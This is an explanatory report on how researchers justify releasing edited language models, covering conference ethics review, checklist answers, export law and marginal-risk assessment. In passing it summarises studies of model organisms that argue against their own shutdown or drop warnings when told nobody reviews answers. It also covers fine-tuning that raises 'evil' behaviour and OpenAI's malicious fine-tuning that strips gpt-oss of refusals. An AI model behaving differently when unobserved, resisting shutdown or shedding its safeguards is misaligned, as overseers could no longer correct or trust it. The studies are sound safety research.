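At NeurIPS, a paper gets a second review, for ethics, mainly when a reviewer or the area chair who oversees a group of papers flags it as a possible violation of the Code of Ethics. Ethics reviewers then comment on the risks and recommend changes. They are volunteers who handle up to five papers each, according to the call for ethics reviewers from NeurIPS (2026). The authors can read the comments and respond.

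Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but the ordinary reviewers and area chair consider their advice. In extreme cases, the program chairs, who run the selection, can reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality. NeurIPS says that such rejections are rare and that the process is not meant as a punishment. Authors whose papers were rejected this way received detailed guidance and an invitation to revise and resubmit.

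Reviewers do not need the second round when a problem is clear. The NeurIPS handbook gives two examples: a paper on making autonomous weapons more lethal, and one that fails to discuss the dual-use implications of its method. In the dual-use case, the area chair can ask the authors to add the discussion before publication, or reject the paper and encourage them to submit it elsewhere. So although papers are not generally rejected for answering "N/A", one that ignores an evident harmful use still could be. But authors can add the required discussion without changing what they release.

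NeurIPS can also investigate a breach of the code after publication. It may withdraw the paper's publication status, inform the authors' institutions, share their identities with other conferences and impose sanctions at future meetings. These penalties are serious for a researcher, but they don't remove the copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

Timing also limits the review. In 2026 the main ethics review ran from 6 to 20 July, with an emergency period until 13 August. NeurIPS lets authors post their papers publicly before or during review, and authors may already have uploaded the weights by the time an ethics reviewer recommends gated access. A conference can still influence what authors release later and how they describe it. To stop an early release, someone would have to raise the issue before submission, for example in the early internal reviews that Partnership on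 AI recommended.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how often reviewers object to a release. NeurIPS does not publicly label the submissions it sends to ethics review, and if a paper is accepted, its authors decide whether to publish its ethics reviews.

### How authors answered at EMNLP 2025

EMNLP published the checklists of the papers it accepted in 2025, which made it possible to study how seriously authors take such questions. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), of the University of Aberdeen, analysed them in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* They collected 3,214 checklists with 23 questions each, for a total of 73,922 responses. The main track accounted for 1,809 of the papers, and the other 1,405 came from Findings, a companion track for papers with a narrower contribution or less exhaustive tests.

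The checklists were PDF files, and ordinary conversion software often misread the ticked boxes or lost parts of the justifications. Jinnath and Zhao therefore gave a language model both the converted text and an image of each page, and had it fill in a fixed form. They checked 2,911 items from 71 papers by hand and found three errors, so copying errors are unlikely to have affected the results much, though the interpretation of the answers is more open to question.

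**Risks.** The most prominent result concerns question A2, on whether authors discussed potential risks. Jinnath and Zhao report that 53% of authors dismissed the risks or social effects of their work. "Dismissed" is a strong word, because an author who answers "no" says only that the paper doesn't discuss risks, not that there are none. An answer of "N/A" may be correct, for instance for a paper on sentence structure.

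The paper does not divide the 53% into "no" and "N/A". It mentions 223 "no" answers to this question, which would be about 12% of the main-track papers. If that count is complete, most of the 53% were "N/A" answers.

The remaining authors may also have done less than their answers suggest. An author who answers "yes" must point to a section of the paper, and some pointed to a section on limitations that discussed only technical weaknesses. Jinnath and Zhao did not measure how common this was.

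Authors who answer "no" should explain why. Jinnath and Zhao examined 2,074 such cases in the main track. They counted explanations of more than ten words as adequate, one to ten as brief, and none as empty. They found 721 brief and 213 empty explanations, and judged 44.9% of the total poor. In Findings, they judged 44.6% poor.

Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge that length is a crude measure, because ten words can be enough. The eight-word answer "We do not release any models or datasets" would count as poor, although it is more informative than many longer answers. Blank explanations are firmer evidence. Authors left 17.1% of explanations blank on the question about risks, the highest rate for any question, but only 3.1% on the question about their own use of AI assistants.

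**Contradictions.** The checklist has main questions with more detailed ones beneath them. An author who answers "no" to using or creating any code, data or models should not then answer "yes" to having documented them. Jinnath and Zhao report such contradictions in 6% of checklists in their abstract, but in 15.5% of main-track papers (281 of 1,809) and 18.1% of Findings papers in the body. They do not explain the difference, but the 15.5% figure matches the count they give. The part on code, data and models had the most contradictions, in 171 main-track papers. Some authors evidently filled in the form without deciding whether they had used or created any of these, so the checklists are an unreliable record of what researchers release.

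The study covers only accepted papers from one conference in one year, and authors may have revised their papers after completing the checklist. More importantly for releases, knowing whether a paper discusses risks is not enough to tell whether its authors published a risky model or protected it. The results show that many authors give checklist questions about risk little attention, but not how many releases were careless.

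Authors may have a reason to prefer answering "yes". Jinnath and Zhao cite a study by Magnusson and colleagues of 10,405 submissions to language-technology conferences, in which papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often. Better papers may simply justify more "yes" answers, but an author who knows of the pattern could still try to benefit from it. Some authors in the study gave the same answer to every question.

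Jinnath and Zhao recommend that the form disable the detailed questions when the main answer is "no", reject empty justifications and set a minimum length for them. They also want reviewers to check answers about risk more closely. Disabling the detailed questions would remove the contradictions they counted. Authors could meet a minimum length with filler, so closer checks by reviewers would probably do more to improve the justifications.

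### Three answers to the safeguards question

Three papers from 2026, all by teams that edited language models, show how differently authors can interpret the NeurIPS safeguards question. Three papers are far too few to tell how common each answer is.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, looked for bad behaviour that ordinary tests miss. They fine-tuned a small fraction of a model's trainable weights on examples of a behaviour, expecting a model that already had the behaviour to learn to show it openly sooner. They tested this on five model organisms made from Qwen3-8B. Each has one fault, such as leaving out warnings or arguing against its own shutdown, which appears when its instructions indicate that nobody will review the answers. When they trained 5% of the weights, every faulty model showed its behaviour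 more strongly than a matching model without the fault.

Models that developers have trained further for reasoning or medicine tend to answer harmful requests more readily than the models they came from. In *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms*, Li, Si and colleagues (2026) trained small adapters that made such models safer again while largely preserving their specialised skills.

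In *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) improved a technique for changing individual facts in a model. The technique first finds an internal state that would make the model give the new answer, then alters selected weights so that the model produces that state. Each change can disturb other facts, and the team reduced this disturbance by making each change affect fewer of the numbers in the state. They tested 2,000 changes at a time on three models.

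| | Kane and colleagues | Li, Si and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer to the safeguards question | N/A | N/A | Yes |
| Reason given | High-risk models stay private; the datasets are too narrow to pose a high risk | They release no models or datasets | They release only code, configurations and instructions |
| Edited models | High-risk ones withheld | Not released | Not released |
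| Code | In the supplementary material | Released | Released |
| New datasets | In the supplementary material | None released | None released |

Chen and colleagues released essentially the same things as Li, Si and colleagues (code, but no models or new data) but gave the opposite answer. Kane and colleagues, the only one of the three teams to mention keeping high-risk models private, gave the same answer as Li, Si and colleagues. A reader can tell almost nothing from the answers about what each team released or how risky it was.

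The same two teams also gave different answers to item 13, on new assets. Chen and colleagues answered "Yes" and described their code as the new asset. Li, Si and colleagues answered "No" and explained, "No new assets", although they had promised to release their code. Even for a paper without new assets, the official answer is "N/A". Li, Si and colleagues used an earlier version of the template, but the safeguards question and the definitions of "N/A" were the same.

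"N/A" may well be the right answer for Li, Si and colleagues because their edited models are safer than the originals, but they gave a different reason. Withholding the edited models does little to protect anyone, and people who want a safer version must train the adapters themselves. Comparing the edited models with the originals would have been more informative than describing what the team released.

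Chen and colleagues treated the limits of their release as the safeguard. They argued that publishing no edited model reduced the risk that their work would directly enable people to deploy altered ones. That is a reasonable way to read the question, but it fits poorly with their answer to item 10, where they chose "N/A", which officially means that the work has no societal impact. They explained that they had identified no specific harmful consequences. NeurIPS does not expect authors to speculate about every use of a general method, but a technique for replacing outdated facts can presumably insert false ones as well, and that use is easy to foresee.

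Kane and colleagues could also have answered "Yes", because their justification describes a refusal to release high-risk models, which is a safeguard. Their reason for releasing the datasets, that they are "sufficiently narrow", is weaker because research on emergent misalignment found that narrow training data can cause broad misbehaviour. The datasets in several of their experiments have only 200 to 450 examples each, and may not have this effect.

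None of the three teams answered "No". NeurIPS accepts that answer if authors give a good reason, and it would suit authors who think their release carries some risk but have found no workable protection. Authors may avoid it because it looks like an admission of fault, even though the instructions say it isn't.

The checklists also show how reproducibility can weaken a decision to withhold models. Kane and colleagues state that their supplementary material contains all the code and data needed to reproduce their results, with instructions. Readers with that material and suitable hardware could make the faulty models again. Training data alone can give them much of what they need. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on malicious answers from another team's repository. A language model acting as judge then scored its "evil" behaviour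 at about 92 out of 100. The team was studying how to prevent this, and two defences it applied during training kept the score to 32 and 33.

Chen and colleagues likewise published their code, configurations and instructions for running it, and used public base models and benchmarks. The final step of their technique is a direct calculation that needs no long training run. Because they kept the edited weights private, people can't simply download the finished model, but a competent programmer could produce an equivalent one from the repository.

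## When is something "already publicly accessible"?

Lei and colleagues, who edited Google's Gemma-3-4B to improve its mathematics, wrote that they released no "new model weights, datasets, or capabilities beyond what is already publicly accessible". Other teams give similar assurances in different words. The phrase can stand for at least five claims:

- Anyone can get the ingredients: the base model, the training data and the software.
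- Someone has published the method, including settings that work.
- People can already download an equivalent edited model.
- An unrelated model already has the same ability.
- A determined searcher could find the information in the release.

Each claim on the list can be true when the next is false, so readers learn little from the phrase "already publicly accessible" unless the authors specify which claim they mean.

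### How the claims differ

Public ingredients are weak reassurance because nearly every edit, including the dangerous ones, starts from them. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a paper on training language models to use tools, answers "N/A" to the NeurIPS safeguards question, explaining that its method applies to existing open-weight Qwen models and public benchmarks. It also says that no trained models or new datasets are being released, which is more informative. The ingredients can all be available before anyone has published a good way to combine them, as they were for Gemma before Lei and colleagues' paper.

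A team can also publish a method without releasing an edited model, as Chen and colleagues did. In their answer on research ethics, they add that they release no newly trained foundation models. Almost any team that edits a model could say the same, since researchers usually start from a model that someone else trained.

Whether people can already download an equivalent model depends on what counts as equivalent. Hugging Face has many edited models. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports "thousands" of versions of advanced open-weight models with the safeguards deliberately removed, including "hundreds" for gpt-oss, which OpenAI released in 2025. These are round figures from an opinion article and don't show how many of the models work well, but they do show that such models are easy to find. To argue that a new release adds nothing, an author would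 still have to find an edited model made from a comparable base model and check that it performs about as well.

A similar edited model may already be public even if no ordinary model behaves the same way. For example, Li, Dai and colleagues published the faulty models from their work on emergent misalignment. Another team could reasonably say that similar models are already public, but not that ordinary chat models have the same fault.

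Finally, another model may have an ability even though no search would find what it can produce. For example, a strong model can solve a number theory problem written this morning, though no library contains the solution. The claim about a determined searcher therefore suits releases that mainly contain facts, such as a dataset compiled from public documents, but not releases that give people a skill.

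Even for facts, the claim that information is already public ignores the work of finding it. *EditPropBench* (2026) tests whether language models that change one fact in a scientific manuscript also correct the statements that depend on it. The researchers acknowledge that someone could use the results to choose a model likely to introduce unnoticed errors, but they don't believe the test reveals anything "beyond public model behavior". Anyone with access to the models could observe the same behaviour, but doing so took the team about 5,000 requests and about $600, and readers get the comparison for free. That saving is small and so is the likely harm, but the researchers' reasoning would also apply to a comparison that cost far more.

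The claim that an unrelated model has the same ability also depends on how people reach that model. They can keep using a model whose weights they have downloaded, but access to one hosted by a company can end suddenly. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts that Anthropic could not check every user's nationality and so disabled both models for all its customers. The government lifted the restriction nearly three weeks later. Until then, anyone who had justified a release by citing either model would have been relying on one that nobody outside Anthropic could use. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, argues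 that the reversal shows how hard such a restriction is to sustain while comparable models are available elsewhere, but Anthropic had also agreed to additional safeguards, which alone could explain the reversal.

### How Lei and colleagues edited Gemma

The Gemma paper shows how several of these claims can apply to a single edit. The base model, Gemma-3-4B-IT, has about 4 billion weights in 34 layers. Lei and colleagues trained an ordinary adapter on 3,865 number theory problems from MATH, a public collection, and converted the adapter into a task vector.

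They then had to decide which layers to change. For this they used sparse autoencoders, programs that break a layer's internal activity down into thousands of recurring patterns, known as features. A public collection called Gemma Scope 2 has one for every layer of Gemma, with 16,384 features each. For each feature, the team compared its average activity on number theory with its average activity on other subjects:

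specificity of a feature = average activity on number theory ÷ average activity on other subjects

A layer's score is the specificity of its most specialised feature. The team added 0.8 times the task vector to the 14 layers that scored 4 or more and left the other 20 unchanged.

| Version of the model | Number theory | Algebra | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 29.6% | 61.3% | 30.5% |
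| Task vector added to all 34 layers | 30.0% | 58.1% | 29.2% |
| Task vector added to the 14 selected layers | 39.4% | 67.0% | 37.2% |

The selective edit improved scores in five of the seven maths subjects by more than chance would explain, and it made none significantly worse. The team compared more than 30 configurations on the same 540 number theory problems and reported the best, so 39.4% is probably slightly too high. But every strength they tried between 0.7 and 1.1 gave at least 37.8% with these 14 layers, so luck is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

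Lei and colleagues released neither the edited weights nor the task vector. They describe their code as proprietary, and the commands printed in the appendix call programs that readers don't have. But the paper includes the size of the adapter, the learning rate, the number of passes through the data, the strength of the edit and the score of each selected layer. A reader can copy the list of 14 layers without running the autoencoders.

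### Did the team release anything new?

Their assurance is accurate if it refers only to files, because they uploaded no weights or datasets. It seems less accurate if it means that reading the paper doesn't change what people can do.

| Claim | Before the paper | After the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can get the ingredients | Yes | Yes |
| Someone has published the method | Only the general techniques | Yes, with settings |
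| People can download an equivalent edited model | Not from this team | Not from this team |
| An unrelated model has the same ability | Yes, stronger models do | Yes |
| A determined searcher could find the information | Not the settings | Yes, in the paper |

The researchers published their settings, and their experiments suggest how much these matter. When they raised the cut-off for choosing layers from 4.0 to 4.5, this removed three layers, and the improvement in number theory was no longer distinguishable from chance. The improvement was also indistinguishable from chance when they trained the adapter on 20,000 problems from mixed subjects instead of the 3,865 on number theory. Someone with the same public materials could easily have tried either version and given up. But guessing would sometimes have worked, since a block of layers chosen by hand from the middle of the model also produced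 a clear gain in number theory, although it improved only three subjects instead of five.

A reader of the paper can also skip most of the work behind it. The training run cost only about $16, but the reported experiments and an abandoned early search took about 350 GPU-hours, or about $1,400 at the same hourly price. Some of that went on testing an approach that didn't work and on checking the results, so it is not the price of finding the settings alone. It also leaves out the researchers' time, which probably cost much more.

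None of this makes the edit dangerous. The edited model still gets most number theory problems wrong, which Lei and colleagues attribute to the small size of the base model. The base model may also be capable of more than 29.6%, since the team posed the questions in only one way. The best reason not to worry about this edit is that many public models are better at mathematics, and the team could have said so directly. The team's wording would be equally accurate for an edit that gave a model a rare and harmful skill, as long as the researchers withheld the files and published the settings.

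### Is the method no more dual-use than fine-tuning?

Lei and colleagues also argue that their method is no more open to harmful use than LoRA fine-tuning, which anyone can already use. They accept that people could use their method, like any form of fine-tuning, to strengthen harmful abilities.

The comparison is fair with regard to the range of uses, because a person could train an adapter on harmful material with or without the new method. The method doesn't require less compute than LoRA either, because it begins with a LoRA run.

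The argument is less convincing about how well the edit works. Adding the adapter to every layer, the usual approach, raised the number theory score from 29.6% to only 30.0%, while the new method reached 39.4% with the same adapter. If the method is worth publishing because it succeeds where ordinary fine-tuning fails, the authors can't treat the two as equivalent when they discuss misuse. Better training settings might have improved the ordinary adapter, since the team tuned only how strongly it was applied. If so, the new method would add less risk but would also be less of an advance.

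The team also uses different baselines for benefits and risks. It counts the method's lower computation as a benefit relative to full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, but assesses risk relative to LoRA, which had already reduced the computation needed. If the team used LoRA as the baseline for both, much of the reduction would no longer count as a benefit, and the method's better results would become part of the discussion of risk.

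Several limits also make it doubtful that the method would help with a harmful skill. It needs a sparse autoencoder for every layer, and comprehensive public sets exist mainly for the Gemma and Llama families. All the experiments used one model. When the team aimed the method at counting and probability instead of number theory, it had only marginal effects, perhaps because the relevant features are spread over more layers. The results don't show how well it would work outside mathematics. These limits would have supported Lei and colleagues' argument more persuasively than the comparison with LoRA.

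*Copy-as-Decode* (2026), which describes a more efficient way for language models to edit text and code, gives a similar assurance with better reasons. The researchers say they see no dual-use concerns beyond those of running language models in general, because the technique neither enables new harmful abilities nor changes who has access to a model. Readers can check both reasons against the design. Lei and colleagues could not have given the first reason, because their method is meant to increase what a model can do.

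Comparing each new technique only with the last one published also hides the combined effect of many papers, a problem that TMLR recognises in its guidelines.

### Commercial and safety reasons for withholding

A team that keeps its code private may be protecting the public, its business or somebody else's rights. The reason affects what is likely to happen to the code later.

Lei and colleagues work for companies and give no safety reason for withholding their code, and the word "proprietary" suggests a commercial one. Their choice of what to withhold also fits a commercial reason. They published the settings, which took hundreds of GPU-hours to find, but withheld code that a competent programmer could rewrite from the description. Researchers worried about misuse would have had more reason to withhold the settings.

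A company can sell or license proprietary code to customers, and may publish it once the code has lost its commercial value. A team that withholds something because it seems dangerous ought to refuse some of those customers and reconsider only when the danger changes. Readers who mistake commercial secrecy for caution may wrongly assume that someone has assessed the risk. Commercial secrecy can still slow misuse, but in this case it also slows other researchers, who have to rebuild the programs before they can check the result.

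*EditPropBench* gives separate reasons for withholding different files. The researchers don't redistribute the scientific papers they collected, because the papers' authors hold the copyright. They withhold the raw answers of leading commercial models until they have reviewed each provider's licence, but publish the scores so that readers can check the main results. They also withhold data that could identify the people who rated the answers. These decisions aren't safeguards against misuse, and the researchers don't present them that way.

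### When authors make the material public themselves

Calling something "already" public doesn't specify who released it or when. A team can upload an edited model, write a paper about it a month later and correctly state that the paper gives nobody access to anything new. In 2026, one team withheld the tool for making edited models but cited one such model, which its own organisation had posted, as already public.

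A statement like this may be true, but it can't justify the original upload, because the team writes it after deciding to release. If nobody weighed the risks before the upload, saying afterwards that the material is public doesn't make up for that. The useful comparison is with what people could have obtained if the team had released nothing.

The same thing can happen less deliberately. Researchers may have posted their paper and code before filling in a conference's checklist, or a stranger may rebuild an edit from the published settings and upload it. If the original team then releases its own weights because an equivalent model is available, it is relying on a copy that its paper made possible. When the Grover team dropped its application form, by contrast, it pointed to other large language models that came from other groups.

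Whole fields can do this as well. Anyone who uploads another model without safeguards can point to the thousands on Hugging Face, whose uploaders could have said the same. This is why Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to choose the policy they would like everyone to follow. For a single late upload, though, the excuse may be factually sound, because one more model probably changes very little if hundreds of working equivalents exist.

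### What counts as published in US export law

Governments restrict exports of sensitive technology, but they gain little by restricting what everyone can already get. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main US rules, the Export Administration Regulations. These can also affect research inside the country, because sharing controlled technology with a foreign colleague can count as an export.

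The rules exempt unclassified technology and software that is "published", which eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, as it stood in August 2026, defines as available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website, placing it in an open library or handing it out without limit at an open conference is enough. Sending a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a journal's reviewers also counts, if the authors intend it to become public on acceptance.

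The definition doesn't take into account how hard information is to find. A report in one open library is as "published" as the front page of a newspaper, so information is in effect public under the law if a determined searcher could find it. It also doesn't matter who published it. A team can take its own software outside the rules by posting it, but a release statement is weaker when it relies on material the team made public itself.

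There are two exceptions. Some encryption software remains under the rules after publication unless its source code meets certain conditions. So do files for making a firearm, or its frame or receiver, if someone has posted them online in a form ready to load into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool. Officials evidently concluded that posting a ready-to-use file online was not enough to exempt it. An adapter resembles such a file more than a written method does, since the recipient only has to load it.

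The condition about further dissemination also means that the legal exemption favours less cautious researchers. If a team gives an edited model only to approved applicants and forbids them to pass it on, the model is probably not "published" in this sense. A team that puts the same file on an open website doesn't have this problem.

### Fundamental research

A second exemption covers work that researchers have not published yet. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines fundamental research as science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share widely, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The results are exempt if the researchers intend to publish them and are free to do so. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explains that the intention matters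 even if no scientific journal accepts the work. A sponsor can review a paper before publication to protect a patent, if this delays publication only temporarily.

If a team or company chooses to treat technology or software from its research as restricted or proprietary, the exemption no longer applies to that material, and it can come under the export rules. In the Gemma case, the printed method would be "published", but the proprietary code that performs the same procedure could be subject to the rules. Material subject to the rules does not always need a licence. That depends on what the item is, where it is going and who will use it. Code for improving a small model's arithmetic is unlikely to need one for most destinations.

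BIS doesn't distinguish here between commercial caution and concern about misuse. A university group that withholds weights because they might be dangerous has still decided to restrict them.

### How export rules have treated model weights

Neither definition mentions model weights, but in January 2025 BIS introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced closed models. BIS reasoned in the Federal Register (2025) that a model without trained weights produces meaningless output, and that making the weights of an advanced model takes thousands of specialised chips and several months. Foreign rivals who copied the rest of a model would therefore be unable to use it.

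That reasoning doesn't apply to most researchers' edits. If the base model is open, anyone can already download the weights that were expensive to train. The remaining training is often cheap, so a recipient mainly lacks the knowledge of what to do.

The rule exempted open-weight models because their weights counted as published. It also contained legal versions of two of the five claims. According to National Law Review, a model derived from an open-weight model stayed exempt unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. This treated a derived model as public if nearly all of the computation behind it had gone into a public model. Four hours on one of the graphics processors that Lei and colleagues used comes to roughly 10¹⁹ operations, on the order of a millionth of the threshold.

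The other exemption covered closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, because the same ability was already available elsewhere. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, these models needed no licence even if their training had used more than the rule's general threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Each stronger open-weight release would therefore have exempted more closed models.

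BIS used the amount of computation as a proxy for a model's ability, and acknowledged that it was a proxy. This may be reasonable for very large models trained from scratch, but it works poorly for edits, where a few GPU-hours can change a score by ten points or not at all, depending on the layers edited and the data used.

The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it planned to rescind and replace the rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that officials were told not to enforce it. Pillsbury, another law firm, says this left companies to judge the legal risk. In February 2026 BIS sent the White House a final rule that would have rescinded parts of the 2025 rule, then withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action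 Plan Final Rule* (2026).

A future rule on published weights could also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech under US law and recommends that any licensing system include speech protections in case they are.

### "In the public domain" in EU law

The European Union's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, has a similar exemption for technology and software "in the public domain", meaning material that people can get without restrictions on passing it on. Copyright restrictions don't disqualify it. A model given only to approved applicants who may not share it would probably fall outside the definition, as with the American test.

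The two systems differ more over unpublished research. The EU exempts technology from "basic scientific research", meaning work done mainly to gain new knowledge of fundamental principles and not directed primarily at a practical aim. The American exemption depends on whether the researchers intend to publish and are free to do so. A project to raise a model's maths scores could easily meet the American definition but have difficulty meeting the European one. Once the team posts its paper, the difference no longer matters for the method described there, but it can still matter for unpublished technology that the team shares with colleagues abroad.

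## How is the added risk of a release measured?

Export rules turn on whether anyone can get a file. Whether releasing the file makes harm more likely is a separate matter, and researchers discuss it in terms of marginal risk: the harm to expect with the release minus the harm to expect without it. Each possible harm counts in proportion to its probability:

marginal risk = Σ (probability with the release × harm) − Σ (probability without the release × harm)

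Σ means the sum over every kind of harm considered. Suppose a certain fraud would cost $10 million, and its chance of happening within a year is 1% if a team keeps an edited model private and 1.2% if the team publishes it. Publishing raises the expected harm from $100,000 to $120,000 a year, so the marginal risk is $20,000 a year. An author could alarm readers by describing the rise in probability as 20%, or reassure them by describing it as 0.2 percentage points. The marginal risk can be negative if a release helps defenders more than attackers.

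Nobody knows these probabilities precisely for a language model. The company assessments described below rely largely on test scores instead. The companies assume that a model adds little risk if it is no better at dangerous tasks than models people already have.

The result also depends on what the release is compared with. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, allow several baselines, including older technology such as web search, closed models, and a more restricted release of the same model. A model that looks dangerous compared with a search engine can look harmless compared with the open-weight models already on Hugging Face. Kapoor and colleagues note that open language models could supply accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so could the internet, and they cite two studies from early 2024 which found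 that the language models of the time did not significantly improve access to it. They also warn against assuming that a hosted model is safe, because its safeguards can fail too.

### Kapoor and colleagues' six steps

Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from threat modelling, which security engineers use to work out who might attack a system and how. An assessment covers one kind of misuse at a time and has six steps:

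1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Two edited models show how much the outcome can vary. One is the version of Gemma that Lei and colleagues improved at number theory, treated here as if it had been released. The other is an adapter that makes a public image generator produce sexual images of a particular real person. Most of the right-hand column follows Kapoor and colleagues' analysis of this kind of image abuse.

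| Step | Gemma edited for number theory | Adapter for sexual images of a real person |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hard to name; perhaps cheating on homework | People who harass or extort someone they know, or a public figure |
| Existing risk | Stronger public models already solve more of the problems | Photoshop and face-swapping tools; people used one Telegram bot to make over 100,000 sexualised images |
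| Existing defences | Supervised exams | Platforms take images down, and a non-profit coordinates removals |
| Evidence of added risk | None | Non-experts can now depict a specific person; there are documented victims |
| Ease of defending | Little to defend against | Sites can refuse to host the adapter, but images still spread through anonymous or encrypted channels |
| Uncertainties | Effects on behaviour outside mathematics | How many abusers would have made their own adapter |

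The adapter's ingredients are as public as Gemma's. Anyone can download the image generator, and many such generators run on a laptop or a phone. But releasing the adapter saves an abuser the work of training one, and there may be no other adapter for a private individual's likeness. The marginal risk is probably lower for a celebrity whose likeness dozens of people have already uploaded, although all the uploads together harm that person more.

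Kapoor and colleagues conclude that it is unrealistic to stop the spread of the general image models, but that a crackdown on models tailored to this abuse is feasible and warranted. Restricting an edited model can therefore be justified even when restricting its base model would be pointless.

Their other worked example is software that finds security holes automatically. They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too. They explicitly assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Anthropic reported in April 2026 that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities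 and written working exploits without human guidance. Such assumptions can become outdated, so an author citing the 2024 judgement today would need to check it again.

Kapoor and colleagues also applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six of them incomplete. They say these six studies are insufficient on their own to show that open models add risk, though not necessarily wrong. The missing evidence favours release if critics must demonstrate added risk before anyone restricts a model, but favours waiting if researchers must show that a release is safe.

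The framework does not determine whether a team should release a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that it provides no way to weigh risks against benefits, or to count what people lose when a team withholds a model. It also covers only known kinds of misuse. If an edit has effects that surprise its makers, as happened with emergent misalignment, they cannot name the threat at the start.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

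OpenAI measured the risk in much more detail before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Developers of earlier open-weight models had estimated harm by reporting how readily their models refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, objected that this describes only the released version, which attackers can train further. They trained gpt-oss for harm themselves, which they call malicious fine-tuning, to find out how dangerous it could become.

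The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, suitable data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They experimented on a nearly final version of the larger gpt-oss model. They made one version that almost never refused a request and kept its general ability, then used further training to make the model as skilled as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks, because they judged the model far from a high level of it and thought fine-tuning was unlikely to change that.

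The open-weight baselines were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The researchers also tested Perplexity Deep Research, apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to estimate what an open model could do with web access. The closed baseline was OpenAI's o3. For biology, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to approximate what an attacker could get from a closed model by evading its safeguards.

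OpenAI had already judged o3 below the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A fine-tuned gpt-oss that stayed below o3 would therefore probably be below "High" too.

Four main biology tests covered practical knowledge, laboratory errors and the stages of creating a biological threat. Most contained harmless questions that required skills an attacker would also need.

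| Test | Task | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is hard to find in writing | One point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | Too close to all three to separate |
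| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining failed experiments, using procedures that are not online | Worse | Better than all three by more than chance |

On the long written answers, the fine-tuned model scored higher than the experts, who got about 20%. It did not match experts at finding mistakes in procedures, where the human benchmark was 54%, even though the team had built training data for that skill. Part of the improvement in biology came from the model no longer refusing to answer. The ordinary gpt-oss scored zero on the written answers because it refused to give any.

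SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned versions did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so the baseline for these tests doesn't include them.

Cybersecurity training improved gpt-oss very little. The researchers trained it on 264 "capture the flag" exercises, in which a participant breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text, and tested it on a separate professional set. Its score rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain, and stayed below o3's. They also built five simulated computer networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty, and no model completed an attack on any of them without hints.

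Wallace and colleagues offer several reasons. The original gpt-oss had never refused these exercises, so stopping refusals could not reveal any hidden ability. Web access helped with only 4% of attempts. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time or giving up on a promising approach, which OpenAI had already tried to correct in its ordinary training. Other methods of raising the score added at most four percentage points.

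Repeated attempts might make up for a low success rate. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 tries per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. A well-funded attacker searching open-source code in private might accept that many tries, but someone attacking a live system would probably be noticed long before making them all.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability that open-weight models already offered, but did not significantly advance it. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model performed at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss without web access. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model, as did other considerations, such as the available safeguards.

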